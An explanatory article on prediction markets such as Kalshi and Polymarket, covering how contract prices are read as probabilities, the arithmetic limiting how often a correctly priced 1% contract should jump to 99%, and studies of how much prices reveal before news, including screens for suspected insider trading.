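# Why prediction-market prices jump from under 1% to near certainty, and how accurate they are

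## What an event contract is and how its price is read

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade event contracts. Each contract has a Yes side, which pays $1 if a stated event happens under the contract's written rules, and a No side, which pays $1 if it does not. The losing side pays nothing. By convention, a contract's price is the price of its Yes side in cents. Traders and newspapers read that price as a probability, so they take 20 cents to mean a 20% chance.

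The University of Iowa has run small-stakes election markets of this kind since 1988. Intrade, an Irish exchange, made their prices familiar to newspaper readers before it closed in 2013. The two best-known exchanges today are Kalshi, which is regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and Polymarket, which settles its trades on a public blockchain. Sport brought in most of Kalshi's volume in 2025. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) counts 1.24 billion Polymarket trades by about 3.17 million accounts in 2.37 million markets between November 2022 and September 2026. It puts the volume at about $110 billion, but counts every contract at its face value of $1, so a trader who spends $10 on 1,000 contracts at 1 cent each adds $1,000 to the total. Many people who never trade also see the prices. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, said in January 2026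 that its titles would start to carry Polymarket's odds.

Some of these prices rise from near zero to almost $1 within minutes. On May 8, 2025, Catholic cardinals elected Robert Prevost as Pope Leo XIV. Until white smoke rose from the Sistine Chapel, Kalshi and Polymarket both put his chances at between 1% and 2% (CNN, 2025). Silver Bulletin's *Why didn't anyone predict the American pope?*, whose author consults for Polymarket, reports that the smoke at first sharply raised the odds of Pietro Parolin, one of the two favourites, presumably because traders took a quick decision as good news for a frontrunner. At about 1:14 p.m. Eastern time, a cardinal announced Prevost's name. *Contracts On The Next Pope Were Being Traded On Kalshi* (Edelstein, 2025) reports more than 350 trades in Kalshi's market between the announcement and 1:26. Each Prevost contract later paid $1. One Kalshi trader turned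 $526 into $52,641, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, which works out at 1 cent a contract. A Polymarket trader who turned $1,059.51 into $62,355.80 had paid about 1.7 cents a contract.

Kalshi's market on Donald Trump's next press secretary offered similar prices in October 2026. *Kalshi Investigates Three Bets That Stood to Turn $173 Into $9,600* (Tupikova, 2026) describes three small trades at 1 and 2 cents on Katie Zacharia, whom Trump then named. These starting prices are just outside the "under 1%" range, but the difference may be smaller than it looks, since an exchange that quotes in whole cents has no price below 1 cent.

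The papal reports leave out the price in the minutes after the announcement. There is a better record for the chip maker Nvidia, whose board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, though Huang's price started much higher. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang's odds of returning at 11% on Sunday*, reported that Polymarket priced his return at roughly 11% on Sunday evening, November 22, and roughly 19% early on Monday. Nvidia's filing became public at 8:57 a.m. that Monday. Once the company confirmed the news, the price jumped to 97% on Polymarket, and on Kalshi it rose from about 16% to nearly 100% within minutes.

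### From listing to payment

A contract begins when an exchange publishes a question and the rules for deciding the answer. Nobody owns any contracts until the exchange matches a trader who wants Yes with a trader who wants No. Unlike a bookmaker, the exchange leaves the odds to the traders, who together put up the dollar that one of them will collect.

One of the Nvidia trades shows where the money comes from. On the Sunday afternoon, Shalev (2026), in *Someone could pocket $261,000 on a Kalshi bet on Huang's Return*, reports, somebody bought 300,000 Yes contracts on Huang for $39,000, or 13 cents each. If the traders on the other side were opening new positions, they paid the remaining 87 cents for each No, $261,000 in all, and the two stakes together made up the $300,000 that the Yes holder later received. The buyer's profit is then exactly the other side's loss. (Some of the sellers may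 instead have already owned Yes contracts. They would have handed those over for 13 cents each and given up the dollar.)

Traders keep the combined price of Yes and No contracts close to $1. Polymarket uses USDC, a digital token pegged to the US dollar, and anyone can at any time swap one USDC for one Yes and one No, or swap the pair back. If the pair were on sale for 97 cents, a trader could buy it, swap it for $1 and keep 3 cents. If traders were bidding 103 cents for the pair, someone could create pairs at $1 and sell them. Either trade pushes the combined price back towards $1. On an exchange without this swap, a trader could still hold both contracts until payment and collect $1 from whichever won.

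Traders meet in the order book, the list of standing offers to buy and to sell, with a price and a quantity for each. A newcomer can either add an offer to the list and wait, or accept the best one already there. Kalshi's *The Orderbook* works through an example with these best offers, in cents:

| Side | Best offer to buy | Best offer to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 71 | 74 |
| No | 26 | 29 |

The two rows describe the same offers from opposite sides. A trader who will pay 26 cents for No is in effect selling Yes at 74, since the two prices add up to a dollar. Likewise, a trader who will pay 71 for Yes is in effect selling No at 29. The spread is the gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, which is 3 cents here. Anyone who bought both Yes and No immediately would pay 74 plus 29, or 103 cents, for a pair that is certain to pay 100, so "about $1" means $1 plus the spread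 for that buyer. Kalshi's example has 75,000 No contracts on offer at 29 cents, but buyers for only 5,010 at 26. A holder who wanted to sell 10,000 at once would have to take a lower price for those beyond the first 5,010.

Many of the standing offers come from market makers, traders who keep offers open on both sides and earn the spread. Exchanges recruit them, and Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions* required participants in a program running from March 2024 to March 2026 to maintain quotes in designated contracts during specified hours, to tighten spreads.

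Kalshi and Polymarket both run central order books and differ mainly in how they settle trades and decide outcomes. Kalshi holds customers' dollars and checks for itself that an event has met the rules before it closes a market, which is why trading in the papal contracts could continue for some minutes after the announcement. Polymarket matches orders on its own computers, then settles each trade through a program on the Polygon blockchain. The program creates a new pair of Yes and No contracts when it matches a buyer of each, and destroys a pair when it matches a seller of each. Holders of a separate digital token vote on disputed outcomes. Because the blockchain records the price, amount and account addresses of every trade, outsiders can reconstruct Polymarket's whole history, which is why much of the research on jumps uses its data.

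### Which number is "the probability"

News reports quote a single percentage, but it could come from any of several prices. In Kalshi's example, a buyer of Yes pays 74 cents and a seller gets 71, so the midpoint is 72.5. The last trade may have been at either of those prices, or at a different one hours earlier. The choice hardly matters for a busy contract in the middle of the range, but it can matter a great deal for a low-priced contract that rarely trades. Suppose the best offer to buy is 1 cent, the best offer to sell is 5, and the last trade was at 2. A report could then give the chance as 1%, 2%, 3% or 5%, depending on whether it used the offer to buy, the last trade, the midpoint or the offer to sell.

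Platforms use a display rule to decide which price to show. Xmarket, a smaller exchange, shows the midpoint unless the spread is wider than 10 cents, in which case it shows the last traded price. Polymarket's documentation gave the same rule in 2025. A rule like this can change the displayed probability without a trade. Suppose a contract last traded at 1 cent, and the best offers are 1 cent to buy and 12 cents to sell. The spread is 11 cents, so the screen shows 1%. If somebody lowers the offer to sell by one cent, the spread shrinks to 10 cents and the screen shows the midpoint, 6%. Researchers can avoid this switch by using the same measure throughout. Fan and colleagues use the last traded price, after excluding trades under a dollar and wash trades, in which accounts trade with one another and end up with the positions they started with.

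When only one outcome can win, readers can check the displayed percentages by adding them up, because the probabilities cannot total more than 100%. The Kalshi market on Nvidia had three options: an external hire at roughly 57%, an internal one at roughly 33%, and Huang's return at about 16%. These add up to 106%. The excess probably reflects spreads and quotes taken at different moments, and scaling the three back to 100% would put Huang at 15%. The total was almost exactly 100% in Kalshi's busier market on Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, where Schumacher (2026), in *Latest Betting Odds Give Francesca Hong A 70% Chance*, listed the July figures for five candidates as 70%, 23%, 5%, 1.9% and "less than 1%".

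Whether a contract can trade below 1 cent depends on the price step, the smallest amount by which two offers may differ. With a step of 1 cent, trades can take place only at whole cents from 1 to 99. A trader who puts an event's chance at 0.2% will sell Yes at 1 cent, and no buyer can offer less, so the quote stays at 1 cent however unlikely the event becomes. A figure below 1% can then appear only as the midpoint between zero, when there are no offers to buy, and an offer to sell at 1 cent. The 1.9% in the Wisconsin list does not fit a 1-cent step, because the midpoint between two whole-cent prices is always a whole or half cent. Either Kalshi was using a finer step by July 2026 or it rescaled the figures before showing them. Polymarket's trading documentation in 2025 described a step that shrank from 1 cent to 0.1 cents once a price fell below 4 cents or rose above 96. With that smaller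 step, a contract can trade at 0.1 cents and return a thousand times the stake.

The minimum price step limits what a jump "from under 1%" can mean. If prices move in whole cents, a contract at 1 cent may be one that traders give about a 1% chance, or one that they consider almost impossible.

### Why a price passes for a probability

A contract's price can be read as a probability because of expected value. A contract that has a 20% chance of paying $1 is worth 20 cents on average. Anyone who trusts the 20% figure expects to gain by buying below 20 cents or selling above it, and these trades push the price toward 20 cents. This reasoning depends on traders caring only about average profit, not risk, and it leaves out fees and the interest that money could earn elsewhere while the contract is open.

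When traders disagree, the price need not equal their average belief, as the economist Charles Manski pointed out in 2006. In his model, every trader has the same budget and stakes all of it on whichever side looks cheap. Let p be the price as a fraction of a dollar, and s the share of traders who think the event is more likely than p. If each trader has a dollar, this group can buy s/p Yes contracts per trader in the market, and the others can buy (1 − s)/(1 − p) No contracts. Every Yes needs a No, so the two quantities must be equal, which happens only when s = p. At a price of 20 cents in this model, 20% of traders put the chance above 20% and 80% put it below.

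That only loosely determines the average belief. If the optimists put the probability barely above 20% and everyone else puts it at zero, the average is 4%. If the optimists are certain and everyone else is just under 20%, the average is 36%. For a contract priced at p, the average can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². At a price of 1 cent, the limits are 0.01% and 1.99%, which are close in percentage points but differ two-hundredfold in odds.

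Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, also economists, replied that people do not bet everything they have on a slight edge. If traders bet more as the gap between their belief and the price widens, in the way one standard model of risk aversion implies, the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. Fan and colleagues sum up the exchange by saying that how prices relate to beliefs depends on traders' budgets and preferences. Manski's point still counts against some common interpretations of prices. Kalshi's guide for readers, for instance, treats a price above 80 cents as a sign of strong agreement and one between 40 and 60 cents as a sign of uncertainty or disagreement. But the price would also be 50 cents if all traders agreed that a coin had a 50% chance of landing heads.

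Even when a price equals traders' average belief, it is only as accurate as that belief. Silver Bulletin judges that Prevost's price of 1% to 2% before the conclave was probably a fair summary of the conventional wisdom among people who mostly knew little about the Catholic Church.

A single result is weak evidence of whether a price was right. In August 2026, both exchanges gave Francesca Hong roughly a 95% chance of winning the Wisconsin primary, but she lost to David Crowley by less than half a percentage point (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*). Luana Lopes Lara, a founder of Kalshi, wrote, "5% is not 0%." That is correct, but it would also be correct if Hong's true chance had been 60%. Distinguishing between these cases requires a large set of contracts. Calibration is how closely prices match the frequency of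 outcomes across such a set. About 95 of every 100 contracts priced at 95 cents should pay out, and if only 60 do, the prices were too high.

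## How often a correctly priced 1% contract should jump to 99%

If prices are right, one in every hundred contracts at 1% ends up paying $1, and its price has to rise from 1% to 100%. A jump alone therefore doesn't show that the earlier price was wrong. How often jumps happen does matter, because correct prices put a tight limit on it.

A correct price reflects everything traders know, so that among all the situations they cannot tell apart, the event happens as often as the price implies. Traders cannot expect such a price to rise or fall on average. If they knew that a contract now at 1 cent would trade at 2 cents on average tomorrow, then 1 cent would be too low today. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value a martingale. *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability* (Aldous, 2013) points out that theory guarantees this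 property only for probabilities that follow the formal rules of updating. A market price balances the opinions of different people, so Aldous treats the claim that prices are martingales as a hypothesis to check against data.

### The 1-in-99 limit

Suppose a trader buys a contract at 1 cent, planning to sell if the price reaches 99 cents and otherwise to hold it until it settles. Let q be the chance that the price reaches 99 cents or more.

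1. With probability q, the trader collects at least 99 cents. Otherwise the trader collects nothing, because a contract that pays $1 must have passed 99 on the way.
2. The trader therefore collects at least 99q cents on average.
3. When every price is fair, no rule about when to sell can change the average result, so the trader collects 1 cent on average, the amount paid.
4. It follows that 99q is at most 1, and q is at most 1/99, or about 1.01%.

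The chance, q, cannot be below 1% either, since 1% of these contracts pay out. If the price jumps straight to 100%, q is 1%. If it climbs gradually, q is slightly higher, at 1/99 (about 1.01%), because some contracts reach 99% and then fail.

The same argument works for any other level. The table shows the results for 10,000 contracts that start at 1% and whose prices move gradually. If prices moved in sudden leaps, the numbers would be smaller.

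| Price reached | Contracts that reach it | Of these, contracts that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | 4,900 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 |
| 90% | 111 | 11 |
| 99% | 101 | 1 |

*Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts* (Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) derives the general formula behind the last column. Among contracts that start at p and end at zero, the share that ever reach x is (p/(1 − p)) × ((1 − x)/x) if prices move gradually, and no more than that if prices can jump. With p at 1% and x at 99%, the formula gives one in 9,801.

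All this assumes that a price of 1 cent means a 1% chance. Aldous notes that the chance may be lower when a contract has a long time to run. Someone who sells at 3 cents must deposit 97 cents to cover a possible loss, and may prefer to earn interest on that money elsewhere even if the event is sure not to happen. Nobody then pushes the price down, so jumps should be rarer than it implies.

### How much evidence a jump needs

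Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 99% is odds of 99 to 1. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event happened than if it did not. Going from 1% to 50% takes a ratio of 99, and going from 50% to 99% takes another 99, so the full jump takes 99 × 99, or 9,801. A contract at 0.1% needs a ratio of about 98,900 to reach 99%.

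An official announcement can easily be that strong. If the cardinals have elected a certain man, the announcement from the balcony will almost certainly name him. If they have elected someone else, the chance that it names him by mistake may be one in a million or less. The likelihood ratio is then at least about a million, so the starting price of 1% has little effect on the final price.

A rumour that would circulate half the time if the event had happened, and 1% of the time if it had not, is 50 times as likely in the first case, so it should move a 1% contract to about 34%. A second, independent rumour of the same strength would take the price to 96%, but rumours often go back to one source. For a single rumour to justify 99%, it could circulate in at most one of every 9,801 cases where the event had not happened, even if it always circulated when the event had.

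The lower the starting price, the stronger the evidence needed to justify a jump to 99%. For a contract at 16%, a likelihood ratio of about 520 is enough. For a contract at 1%, the evidence must be nearly 19 times as strong.

### Why some prices leap and others drift

The limit of 1 in 99 says nothing about speed. That depends on how the evidence arrives.

Take an event that would come as a surprise, such as a resignation, and a contract that asks whether it will happen within 30 days. Suppose that it is equally likely to happen on each day, and that nobody gets any warning. A price of 1% then implies a daily chance of about 0.0335%, because thirty such days leave a 99% chance that nothing happens. As quiet days pass, less time is left, and the price falls. With r days left out of 30, the correct price is

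1 − 0.99^(r/30).

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens within 30 days, and the event has the same small chance of happening each day, for a 1% chance overall. While the event hasn't happened, the correct price falls as the deadline approaches, to 0.50% on day 15, 0.10% on day 27 and 0.03% on day 29. If the event happens, the price jumps straight to 100%. On the first day, the holder has a 99.97% chance of losing about 0.033 cents and a 0.0335% chance of gaining 99 cents, and the two balance. The correct price is never between 1% and 99%, and the jump may start well below 1% even though the event is no less likely on any given day.

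Polymarket's contract on a US strike on Iran by February 28, 2026 followed a similar course from a much higher starting price. Fan and colleagues report that it traded near 60% on January 30, at 20% on February 21 and at 7% the day before the strike, which came on the 28th. If the chance of a strike had been the same each day, a price starting at 60% would have fallen to 20% to 22% on February 21 and 3% to 6% the day before the strike, depending on whether the deadline is taken as the start or the end of February 28. The actual prices were close to these, though this may be partly luck, since traders were also reacting to a month of news. In a wider set of conflict contracts with several deadlines each, Fan and colleagues compared the dates implied by prices with those implied by a constant daily chance. Using prices reduced the error, measured by a logarithmic score, by only 9%, with an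 uncertainty range from −7% to 26%.

The daily chance need not be constant. If it rises towards the deadline, as it might for a regulator that tends to decide at the last moment, the price stays up longer before it falls. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) tested whether a constant daily chance fit Polymarket events in politics, regulation and business. It did not fit pooled data on 57 events since 2024, but it did fit the largest single category, 22 formal regulatory decisions. Mixing categories can produce this result even if the daily chance is constant within each kind of event, because the faster kinds happen early and drop out, which lowers the average daily chance among the rest. The samples are small and contain only events that did happen, so a constant chance is only a reasonable first approximation.

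A vote count is different because the evidence comes in pieces. Suppose that a candidate starts the evening at 1%, and that each batch of results is five times as likely if the candidate is going to win as if not. The correct price then rises from 1% to 99.4% in six steps, passing through 5%, 20%, 56%, 86% and 97%. Most contracts that begin to rise this way fall back, which doesn't happen when the event is a complete surprise. By the same arithmetic as in the table, up to 500 of 10,000 contracts at 1% would reach 20%, and 400 of those would fail.

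### When one of many longshots has to win

In an election with many candidates, one of the longshots may well win. If three favourites each have a 20% chance and forty other candidates each have 1%, the chance that one of the forty wins is 40%. The headline "1% candidate wins" would fit any of them. The surprise should therefore be judged by the combined probability of all the longshots, which in a conclave can be much higher than the 1% to 2% that traders gave Robert Prevost.

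A candidate can also start with a fair chance, fall to 1% and still win. A candidate who starts at p falls to 1% with probability at most (1 − p)/0.99 and then wins one time in a hundred, so the chance of doing both is at most (1 − p)/99. Adding these limits over n candidates whose starting chances total 1 gives (n − 1)/99. With twenty candidates all starting above 1%, up to 19% of races should have a winner whose price was once as low as 1%. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner give this formula for any low point. For example, if prices move gradually, the eventual winner of a race between three equally likely candidates should fall to 20% or lower half the time.

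Aldous uses a similar argument to calculate how many candidates should reach a given price at some point in a race. If every candidate starts below b cents and prices move gradually, a trader can buy one contract on each candidate whose price reaches b cents, at that price. Exactly one of those contracts will pay 100 cents, so if prices are fair, the trader will buy 100/b contracts on average. In the 2012 race for the Republican presidential nomination, many commentators thought that an unusual number of candidates had risen and fallen. On Intrade, five candidates reached 20% and three reached 33.3%, both exactly as expected, while ten reached 12.5%, compared with an expected eight. This is only one race, but it shows how easily people can mistake ordinary price movements for unusual ones.

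### How much a price should move in total

Jumps are rare, so a test that also uses smaller price changes would help. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) provides one. The test adds up the squares of all the changes in a contract's price, measured in fractions of a dollar, until the contract pays or expires. If the price is always correct and starts at p, the expected total is p(1 − p), however the news arrives.

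To see why, call p(1 − p) the uncertainty of a price. It is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Let x be the price now and y the next price, with E standing for the expected value. Since E[y] = x, the expected squared change is

E[(y − x)²] = E[y²] − x².

The expected fall in uncertainty is

x(1 − x) − E[y(1 − y)] = E[y²] − x².

For a correctly priced contract, the expected squared price change at each step equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty falls from p(1 − p) to zero over the life of the contract, so the expected squared changes add up to p(1 − p).

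At p = 0.01 the total should be 0.0099. If the price makes a single move, it rises by 0.99 with probability 1% and falls by 0.01 with probability 99%:

0.01 × 0.9801 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.0099.

Suppose instead that the price first moves to either 50% (with probability 2%) or zero, and the contract then settles. The first step contributes 0.0049 and the second 0.0050, which again add up to 0.0099. By this measure, contracts that stop at 50% on the way to $1 move less than those that jump there directly, but the contracts that reach 50% and then fail add enough movement to keep the total the same.

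Augenblick and Rabin's test divides the average movement in a set of forecasts by the average fall in uncertainty, and the ratio should be 1. If it is higher, the forecasts swing too much and tend to come back towards 50%. If it is lower, they move too little for the certainty they gain. The test can pick up errors that a calibration check misses. For example, someone who looks only at the latest piece of news and forgets earlier news can be perfectly calibrated and still change their mind far too often.

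| Forecasts | Sample | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers on world events, 2011–2014 | 3,408 people, 291 events | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, an algorithm for baseball games, 2006–2010 | 11,753 games | 0.93 |
| Prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, 2006–2014 | 286,257 events | 1.05 |
| The same Betfair prices without very small trades | | 1.01 |

The market did much better than the individual volunteers, and most of its small excess came from tiny trades. But an average close to 1 can hide errors in opposite directions. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) divides Betfair's games into 24 stretches of time. Prices moved too much early in a game, when there is little to learn, and too little late in a game, when each minute is more informative. The same pattern appeared in options on the S&P 500 share index, and in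 an experiment where people had to guess from a playing card which of two decks it came from. In the sports markets, the switch came at about the amount of movement produced by a single change of 12 percentage points. If this carries over to event contracts, prices should tend to move too little after strong news rather than too much. That is far from certain, because the finding concerns averages over stretches of a game and not the response to an announcement.

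We also can't learn much from these results about contracts at 1%, because Augenblick and Rabin took from each game the contract whose first price was closest to 50%. They advise against using the test on data with a total movement below 3, so testing contracts at 1% would require at least about 300 of them. With fewer, the result depends almost entirely on whether any of them happens to jump. In a set of 100 correctly priced 1% contracts, there is a 37% chance that none does.

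Pipping-Gamón and Wyner test the extremes directly, using the win probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN publishes during games. In a contest between two teams, the eventual loser should have reached a 90% chance of winning in at most one game in nine, unless the favourite started above 90%. They checked how often losers' highest probabilities were among the most extreme tenth that the theory allows. The share was 8.6% in 1,832 National Football League games, which is consistent with correct forecasts, but 13.1% in 8,261 National Basketball Association games, which is too high to be chance. These probabilities come from ESPN's models, not from traders, but they show that published probabilities can be near-certain too often even with plenty of data to learn from.

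### Why the jumps that people hear about prove little

Among 10,000 independent contracts correctly priced at 1%, about 100 should jump to 99%, and the number should fall between 80 and 120 about 95% of the time. If only 1% of Polymarket's 2.37 million markets had at some time been correctly priced at 1%, those markets alone would have produced about 237 jumps. The jumps would cluster, because contracts are often linked. For example, the strike on Iran caused 18 contracts that had still been trading a week earlier to settle as Yes.

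Newspapers have good reason to report the 100 contracts that jumped and ignore the 9,900 that did not. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) identified 44,976 price moves of at least five percentage points with heavy one-sided trading in 2024 and 2025, and matched Polymarket's markets to 6,990 English-language articles. In the days after such a move, articles cited a market's odds about 33% more often than at other times. How prominent the market already was mattered more than the size of the move. Some of the increase may reflect events that both moved the price and made news. Ibrahim and Zaki also excluded the last 48 hours before each resolution, when many jumps to 100% take place, so their figure supports the view that coverage favours markets whose prices have moved sharply, but does not measure how strongly it favours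 those jumps.

A jump is stronger evidence of mispricing when the contract was chosen before it jumped than when it was found by searching for jumps. Suppose someone picks a contract at 1% in advance and wants to know whether its true chance is 1% or 10%. A jump is ten times as likely if the true chance is 10%, so seeing one should raise the odds of that explanation tenfold. Augenblick and Rabin make the same point with a move from 5% to 100%. If that is the only observation, it is enough to reject the earlier belief at the usual 5% significance level. But if someone searches thousands of contracts for one that jumped, they will almost certainly find one whether the prices were right or much too low, so finding it is hardly evidence either way.

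One jump proves that the event was possible, so a price of zero would have been wrong. To argue that 1% was also wrong, a critic needs evidence besides the outcome, such as public information that traders overlooked before the news, or a count of similar contracts that includes those whose events never happened.

Nechepurenko's most extreme cases are hard to interpret without such a count. A Polymarket contract on whether newly released files on Jeffrey Epstein would name Prince Andrew opened at 89%, fell to 0.1% and then resolved Yes. Another, on Daniel Noboa winning Ecuador's 2025 presidential election, opened at 60%, fell to 1.4% and also resolved Yes. Traders may have badly misjudged both. The recorded event times may also be wrong, since a second check of 50 markets agreed on the exact date in only 57.8% of cases. Both contracts also come from a sample that includes only events that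 happened. They need to be compared with contracts whose prices collapsed in the same way but that resolved No, which Nechepurenko leaves to later work.

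## How much prices reveal before the news

A price of 1% can be correct given what traders know and still be far from what they would pay if they knew more. How much they can know depends on the event. A central bank publishes its meeting dates and usually hints at its decisions, while an army planning an air strike tries to hide whether and when it will happen. Fan and colleagues measured the difference on Polymarket by looking at the earlier prices of events that happened.

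Their main measure is recall, which is calculated by taking the events that happened and finding the share priced at 50% or more at a given time beforehand. How often prices were on the right side of 50% would be a poor guide to surprises, because 74% of Polymarket's settled Yes/No markets resolved No. Someone who called every event unlikely would usually be right but would miss everything that happened.

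### Prices before 208 unscheduled events

Fan and colleagues began with 3,686 markets on geopolitical conflicts. They kept those that resolved Yes, could be settled by a single news report, and had timing that mattered to the hour. They removed elections, official statements and anything scheduled in advance, and merged contracts settled by the same event. That left 256 events, such as strikes, ceasefires and meetings between leaders.

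Establishing when each event became public was harder. Polymarket's official resolution comes later, after a waiting period and sometimes a dispute, so the researchers had a language model search the web for the earliest report that met the contract's rules. They ran two independent searches for each event and used a third to settle conflicting answers. The first two agreed to within five minutes only about half the time. The researchers dropped events whose times still differed by more than six hours or failed other checks, which left 208. They compared these with 51 interest-rate decisions by five central banks, whose announcement times are official.

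For each event, these figures use the most heavily traded contract that settled as Yes. Seven days before the first report, that contract was priced at 50% or more in 43% of the geopolitical events that had one trading at the time. The share was 56% (109 of 193) one day before, 64% six hours before and 78% one minute before, so the contract was still below 50% in more than a fifth of cases a minute before the news. For the central banks, the share was already 98% a week before and 100% a day before.

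Recall rose about as much in the last six hours before the news as in the six days from a week before to a day before. Leaks could explain some of that late rise, but so could errors in the news dates, which Fan and colleagues consider precise to hours, not minutes. If the searches missed an early report, traders reacting to it would seem to have known in advance. Among the 126 events whose searches agreed to within six minutes, recall rose only from 67% to 75% over the last six hours, which suggests that dating errors account for part of the rise.

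Prices gave far more warning of talks than of attacks. One day before the first report, the median price was 97% for 61 talks, meetings and calls, 76% for 18 sanctions and diplomatic measures, and 32% each for 49 military strikes and 22 ceasefires. Diplomats often announce meetings in advance, and governments have good reason to keep attacks secret. After adjusting for deadlines and trading volume, prices for talks were still 37 percentage points higher than for strikes (uncertainty range 24 to 48). Heavily traded contracts gave no more warning than lightly traded ones.

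Prices can be accurate and still have low recall. If traders correctly gave each of 100 possible strikes a 32% chance, about 32 would happen, but recall would be zero because every price was below the 50% cut-off. The sample leaves out strikes that traders expected but that never came, so it shows how much warning prices gave, not whether they were too low. The cut-off also counts a contract at 49% as a miss, the same as one at 1%.

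The contracts on 76 of the 208 events opened less than a week beforehand, so their prices could not have given a week's warning. The evidence is also limited to events in conflict and diplomacy, and to prices from one exchange.

### One question with many deadlines

Some of the misses come from how exchanges phrase their questions. Polymarket often lists the same question with several deadlines, each as a separate contract, in a set called a deadline ladder. The ladder on whether the United States would strike Iran had 63 deadlines between January 11 and December 31, 2026. A strike that meets one deadline also meets every later one, so each contract should cost at least as much as those with earlier deadlines.

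These were three of the prices on February 21, a week before the strike. The last column divides each by the December price.

| Deadline | Price | Chance of a strike by then, if one comes by December 31 |
|---|---|---|
| February 28 | 20% | 27% |
| March 31 | 63% | 84% |
| December 31 | 75% | 100% |

Traders thought a strike was likely, but not that week, so the low price of the February contract was misleading on its own. Subtracting one price from the next gives a 20% chance of a strike by the end of February, 43% in March, 12% later in the year and 25% for no strike.

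Twenty-five of the contracts were trading that day. Seven had deadlines before the strike, and all seven were correctly priced below 50%. The other 18 later settled as Yes because of the strike, but only eight of them were priced above 50% that day, and those eight all had deadlines at the end of March or later. Whether prices "predicted" the strike a week ahead therefore depends on the contract.

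The day before the strike, the February contract was down to 7%. Of the 19 contracts about to resolve Yes, 16 were below 50%, and all 16 had deadlines within 16 days of the strike. Traders had made the opposite mistake in January, when the contract for a strike by January 31 reached 78% on the 14th but resolved No.

Fan and colleagues found the same pattern in other events. One day before the first report, the median price was 10% for contracts whose deadline was at most a day after the event, and 78% for those whose deadline was at least 90 days after it. For 72 events with contracts trading on at least two deadlines, the median price was 43% for the nearest deadline and 72% for the farthest. So when a contract jumps from 10% to 100% just before its deadline, traders may have expected the event and been surprised only by its date.

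### Separating "whether" from "when"

The last column of the table suggests a way to separate the two questions. Let F(d) be the chance that the event happens by deadline d. It is the product of two parts:

F(d) = π × G(d).

Here π is the chance that the event happens by the last deadline, and G(d) is the chance that it happens by deadline d if it happens by the last one. For the February contract, π is 0.75 and G(d) is 0.267, so the chance that the event happens by that contract's deadline is 0.75 × 0.267, or about 0.20.

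Fan and colleagues scored each ladder's forecast by the logarithm of the probability that it gave to what actually happened. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the score splits exactly into a part for "whether" and a part for "when". Using only the three deadlines in the table, the forecast of February 21 gave 20% to what happened, and its score in bits is

log₂ 0.20 = log₂ 0.75 + log₂ 0.267, or −2.322 = −0.415 − 1.907.

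A score closer to zero is better, so most of this forecast's loss came from the date. To measure how much information prices contained, the researchers compared them with forecasts that lacked it. For "whether", they used the share of similar ladders whose event happened. For "when", they used a forecaster who knew the market's π but spread it over the remaining time with a constant daily chance. On February 21, that forecaster would have given only about a 3% chance to a strike by the 28th. The market's 20% was much better, so its prices that day did contain information about the date.

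Prices usually revealed little before the news. Over 12,573 daily readings of 282 ladders, they added 0.25 bits of information about whether the event would happen and 0.04 bits about when. What traders knew about whether it would happen raised the probability on the actual outcome by about 19% on average, and what they knew about the timing raised it by about 3%. Timing made up 13% of the total information.

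Part of this imbalance comes from the method, which sets the "when" score to zero if the event never happens, as in two thirds of the readings. But even in the other third, timing information came to only 0.11 bits. This estimate is also uncertain. The ladders come from only 45 conflicts or similar storylines, and the range for the timing gain includes zero.

Days when π was already at least 50% provided 96% of the timing information. When π was below 20%, prices predicted the date less accurately than the constant daily chance did. The dates that prices implied were also far off a day before the event. Of 50 events with at least two deadlines trading at that point, 42 had a deadline priced at 50% or more. The first such deadline, taken as the implied date, fell a median of 18 days after the event.

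A reader who wants to know about the coming week can still do better with the whole ladder than with one contract. If the nearest suitable deadline is a month away, its price also covers the three later weeks. Estimating the chance for the next seven days from all the deadlines removes that excess. When Fan and colleagues treated 50% or more as a warning, 44.5% of the warnings from whole ladders were right, against 24.1% from single contracts. But warnings from whole ladders preceded only 18.8% of the events that came within a week, compared with 43.5% for single contracts.

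### How researchers look for leaks

Prices can rise before the news because careful traders notice public clues or because somebody trades on secret information. Public blockchain records show which account bought what and when, but not what its owner knew, so researchers have to infer that from the pattern of trades.

The best-known example is the same strike on Iran. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes six newly created Polymarket accounts that made about $1.2 million on the contract for a strike by February 28, buying at prices as low as 10 cents. One account, Magamyman, placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance, and made about $553,000. According to Quartz, the $1.2 million figure comes from Bubblemaps, a firm that analyses blockchain data.

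Two later papers by Nechepurenko (2026) differ on which strike these accounts bet on. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* cites Mitts and Ofir but places the trades before Iran's attack on Israel in October 2024, while *ForesightFlow* gives February 2026. The later date is correct, because Mitts and Ofir name both the US-Israeli strike of February 28, 2026 and the contract.

To find out whether such cases were part of a wider pattern, Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each pairing of an account with a market on five signs:

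- a bet that is large compared with other people's bets
- a bet that is large compared with the account's own usual bets
- a high profit
- trading shortly before the event
- trading mostly in one direction

They flagged 210,718 pairs. These won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in what the authors call anomalous profit.

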